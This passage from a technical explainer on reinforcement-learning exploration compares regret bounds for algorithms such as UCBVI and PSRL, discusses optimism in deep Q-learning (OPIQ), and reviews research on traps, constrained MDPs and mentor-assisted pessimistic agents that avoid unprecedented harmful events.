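| UCBVI | With probability 1 − δ | None | √(H³SAK) | Every problem |
| Bayes-UCBVI | With probability 1 − δ | Several per entry, to estimate the quantile | √(H³SAK) | Every problem |
| OPSRL | With probability 1 − δ | About 300 per entry in the example | √(H³SAK) | Every problem |
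| SSR | In a constant share of episodes | One number | √(H³SAK) | Every problem |
| RLSVI | At the start, in at least 16% of episodes | One per entry | H³S√S · √(AK) | Every problem |
| PSRL | Not required | One model | √(H³SAK) | The average over the agent's prior |

Planning takes on the order of S²AH operations per episode for all six, or 4,000 in the running example. OPSRL multiplies this by its number of draws, giving about 1.2 million, and Bayes-UCBVI multiplies it by the number of draws it uses per quantile. On their chain, Osband and Van Roy found that taking the best of several draws performed almost exactly like plain PSRL, so the extra computation provided a worst-case guarantee but no visible improvement.

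PSRL also seems to tolerate a wrong prior better than its theory guarantees. Osband and Van Roy gave it a uniform Dirichlet prior, which makes a chain with a single rewarding path very unlikely, and it still learned every chain. On a chain of ten states, they varied the strength of the prior over several orders of magnitude with little effect. Some runs failed only when the agent treated its reward observations as far more precise than they were, and so became certain too soon.

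## What the guarantees assume: small tables, fresh starts and harmless mistakes

The best possible regret, √(H³SAK), grows with the number of states. With a million states, 4 actions and 10 steps, bringing the average loss down to 1 per episode takes on the order of SAH³ episodes, or 4 billion. A million is a small number of states, since a greyscale game screen of 42 by 42 pixels with 256 shades can show more than 10^4,000 different images.

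Large problems also make the bonus useless. An agent that sees a slightly different image at every step, for example, has a visit count of zero for almost every state, so it rates almost all of them as equally promising.

The agent can avoid this when transition probabilities are linear in d known features. What it learns in one state then carries over to others, and the bonus depends on how well past data cover an action's features instead of on a count. Zhang and colleagues give d√(H³K) as the best rate for this setting, achieved by the optimistic algorithm LSVI-UCB++. With 100 features and 10 steps, bringing the average loss down to 1 takes on the order of 10 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. The first efficient algorithm for this setting, from 2020, had a bound about 32 times as large in this example. But someone has to supply the right features, and the proof does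 not cover a neural network that learns its own.

### When a neural network replaces the table

A deep Q-learning agent such as DQN can handle images because its neural network applies what it learns in one state to similar states. But each update also shifts the estimates for actions the agent has never tried. Rashid and colleagues demonstrate this on a small regression task by training ten networks, initialized to give high outputs, on a few data points. Away from those points, the trained networks' outputs differed widely, so an estimate that starts high may not stay high where there are no data.

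In practice, most networks start with outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. The usual remedy, a reward bonus based on approximate visit counts, raises the estimate only for actions the agent has already taken. Suppose one action pays 0.1, another pays 1, and both estimates start at zero. A greedy agent has a one-half chance of trying the 0.1 action first. If it does, that action's estimate rises above zero while the other stays at zero, so the agent keeps choosing it and earns 0.9 less than it could in every later episode. A reward bonus makes this worse by raising the wrong action's estimate further.

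Rashid and colleagues' agent, OPIQ, adds optimism outside the network, using the same term as their tabular agent, C/(N + 1)^M, but with N as an approximate count. With C = 1 and M = 2, the action that gave a reward of 0.1 scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 after one try. The untried action scores 1, so the agent tries it next.

Adding the term when choosing actions makes the agent try new actions in its current state. Adding it to the update targets also raises the value of earlier states, which gives the agent a reason to return to states where it has not tried every action.

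To get counts for the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers shrank each screen to 11 by 8 cells with 8 shades and used a table to count how often each reduced screen appeared. If such a scheme is too fine, everything looks new again, and if it is too coarse, the agent treats unexplored situations as familiar.

They tested OPIQ on three problems with rare rewards:

- **A chain of 100 states.** An episode lasts 109 steps, with a reward of 1 at the far end and 0.001 at the near end. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or about 900 episodes, with 20 runs per method. DQN with a reward bonus did not reliably find the far end. Raising the network's starting output to 1 helped a great deal here.
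- **A maze that the agent sees as an image.** The goal pays 10, and an episode lasts at most 250 steps. Over a million steps and eight runs per method, only OPIQ and its reduced versions found the goal. A higher starting output made almost no difference this time.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** In 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, OPIQ reliably reached 12 rooms, significantly more than the other methods. This test had four runs per method.

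The most informative comparison is between DQN with a reward bonus and a reduced OPIQ, which differs only in adding an optimism term when choosing actions. Only the reduced OPIQ found the goal in the maze. Compared with the full OPIQ, leaving the term out of the updates mostly made results vary more between runs.

The settings that worked best were very different from those in the theory, though. In the maze, the agent used C = 100 for choosing actions and C = 0.01 for updates. No policy can earn more than 10 there, so the first value is ten times what optimism requires, while the second is far too small to make the estimate of an untried action optimistic. The agent also took some random actions. The regret proof covers the version with a table, and the experiments are better evidence for trying new actions deliberately than for optimism as the earlier sections define it.

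Optimism has not become standard in deep Q-learning research either. For instance, the 2025 Atari agents of Nagarajan and colleagues used ε-greedy exploration.

### When a mistake outlasts the episode

In an episodic problem, the agent starts afresh after H steps whatever it has done. The optimistic agent in the 20-step chain loses 21 episodes by dropping into the dead end before it finds the reward. Without resets, it would be stuck there after the first drop. UCRL2 has no episodes, but its bound is proportional to the diameter, which is infinite if the agent can never leave some state, so in that case the bound guarantees nothing.

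Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly in a world without resets. They allow any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, even if those probabilities depend on the agent's whole history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

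The argument needs one assumption about the real environment, that the agent's future reward never converges to the maximum. The paper calls this assumption "No Heaven".

1. Pick any plan, such as pulling a certain lever, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent pulls the lever in that situation only three times in its whole life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the fourth pull and pays the maximum reward forever after it. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well.
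3. In the second environment, the best policy pulls the lever. The agent never does, and by the No Heaven assumption its reward stays below the maximum. It therefore falls short of the best policy again and again, which contradicts its being asymptotically optimal in every environment.
4. The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of pulls, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often. If each pull destroys it with a probability of at least 1%, its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is about 0.004%.

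An optimistic agent would act as if it were in the second environment, since the data cannot rule it out. But the theorem covers *any* asymptotically optimal agent, optimistic or not. This includes an agent that samples environments from a posterior, much as PSRL does, and Inq, which explores in proportion to how much it expects to learn. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal when its horizon is bounded.

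The exact conclusion is that the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated". "Incapacitated" means that, from some point on, no recurring situation gives the agent even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. This is no loss for a chess program, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent acting in the physical world would lose most of its abilities, since almost any useful tool can also do harm.

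The No Heaven assumption matters less than it seems, because the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without it. The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent could run for centuries before it takes a rare and fatal step, and a machine with a limited working life might never take one.

Asymptotic optimality is the easiest premise to reject. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs about all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries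 it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again. An agent that stops exploring in this way also never pulls the lever a thousand times. But if the change comes at step 500, it gets only half the possible reward from then on.

Having a small table of states and actions does little to protect an agent from traps. In a finite problem with fixed probabilities, an agent can rule out an action after enough bad results, but UCBVI gives every untried action the highest possible value, and a single visit to a trap can do permanent harm. The guarantees in the earlier sections therefore depend on resets, or on a simulator in which mistakes do no damage. Cohen and colleagues compare this with parents, who try to arrange things so that a child can break an arm but not a neck.

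### Putting a limit on harm

Even with resets, a disaster counts toward regret as just one bad episode. In the running example, the optimal rate gives a regret of 200,000 over a million episodes. An agent could stay within that and still earn nothing in 20,000 episodes. Raising the penalty for a disaster from 10 to 1,000 does not change this, because the worst-case bound grows in proportion to the range of possible rewards and still allows 20,000 disasters.

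In a constrained MDP, each action has a reward and a separate cost between 0 and 1 that represents harm. The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost of an episode at or below a limit τ. For example, suppose an episode is a single choice of driving speed and the limit is 0.3. Driving fast earns 1 and costs 1, and driving slowly earns 0.2 and costs 0. The best policy chooses at random, driving fast 30% of the time, and earns 0.44 on average.

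Because the best policy may have to randomise, choosing the highest Q-value in each state no longer works. The agent can instead solve a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step.

The agent now has to keep both its reward regret and its violation small. The violation is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit, summed over episodes, and it depends on whether safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. If the limit is 0.3 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 0.6 for 10,000 episodes, the violation is zero with offsetting and 1,500 without.

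*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) extends UCRL2 and UCBVI to this problem. Its agents are optimistic about both reward and cost, so they treat poorly known actions as safer than the data suggest. Otherwise, a high cost estimate could wrongly exclude the best permitted policy. For the main algorithm, OptCMDP, reward regret and constraint violation each grow like √K, and safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones. The paper also analyses methods that need less computation, which penalise cost and raise the penalty whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit. For these it proves only a weaker guarantee, in which safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

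An agent that is optimistic about cost breaks the cost limit while it learns. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, combine optimism about reward with caution about cost. Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit by a margin m. The agent adds a bonus to every estimated reward and another to every estimated cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, bonuses included, among those whose inflated cost is within the limit. The agent plays only the safe policy until that policy passes a slightly stricter version of this cost test.

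This caution can exclude the best policy, which would normally invalidate the regret proof. Liu and colleagues address this with a mixture that plays the best policy in as many episodes as the inflated costs allow and the safe policy in the rest. The mixture earns less reward than the best policy, so they increase the reward bonus to cover the difference. A smaller margin requires a larger bonus.

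Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know the cost of a safe policy but not the policy itself. It penalizes cost and underestimates it when planning, but it uses a stricter cost limit that relaxes towards τ over time. The table gives the leading terms in Liu and colleagues' notation, without constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Agent must know | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
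| OptCMDP | The limit | H²√(S³AK) | H²√(S³AK), no offsetting |
| OptPess-LP | A safe policy and its cost | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | None, with probability 1 − δ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some safe policy | (H³/m)√(S³AK) | Does not grow with K, offsetting allowed |

The guarantees are weak for small K. In the running example, H²√(S³AK) is 6.3 million, while an agent can lose at most 10 million. With m = 1, the other two regret bounds exceed the largest possible regret until about 40 million episodes. The constant that bounds the violation of OptPess-PrimalDual is about 400 million, more than an agent could accumulate in 40 million episodes. With δ = 0.01, OptPess-LP inflates costs so much that the agent would repeat the safe policy for well over 100 million episodes before trying anything else, so at first it achieves zero violation by not exploring.

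Sometimes the agent does not know the limit either and has to estimate it. For that case, *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) offers a choice between a cautious and an optimistic estimate, and recommends the optimistic one only where some risk is acceptable in return for faster learning. Reward regret and violation then both grow like √K.

### Planning for the worst and asking for help

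A constraint works only if the designer can quantify the harm in advance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, want an agent that avoids disasters nobody has thought to describe. They reverse an earlier optimistic agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter. Their agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share β of its belief, say 95%, and follows the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

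Such an agent has no reason to try anything new, so a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, does the exploring. At each step, the agent draws one plausible model of the world and one of the mentor. If the mentor's value under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

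Their safety theorem nearly reverses the trap argument. For any event that has never happened, one can imagine a world that is identical to the real one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever after. No data can rule this world out before the event occurs. If β is high enough, the agent always considers this world, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks something else or asks the mentor. So with high probability it never causes the event for the first time, even if nobody told it that the event was bad.

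The required β can be very high. If the agent initially gives the imagined world a probability of 0.0001, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a β of 99.9999%. The protection also blocks good novelties as well as bad ones, and it depends on the mentor, who can still cause the event. In general, the agent's calculations are intractable.

Cohen and colleagues tested a related agent, Mentee, that can be run in practice. It asks its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and otherwise maximises expected reward without pessimism. The test used a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell held a trap with a probability of 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which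 explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor, so the test is better evidence for the value of knowing where the traps are than for any particular exploration rule. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own estimates.

A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, however high β is. Their performance guarantees, like those of Cohen and colleagues, hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how many steps this takes. No algorithm can have a general regret bound in environments that may contain traps.
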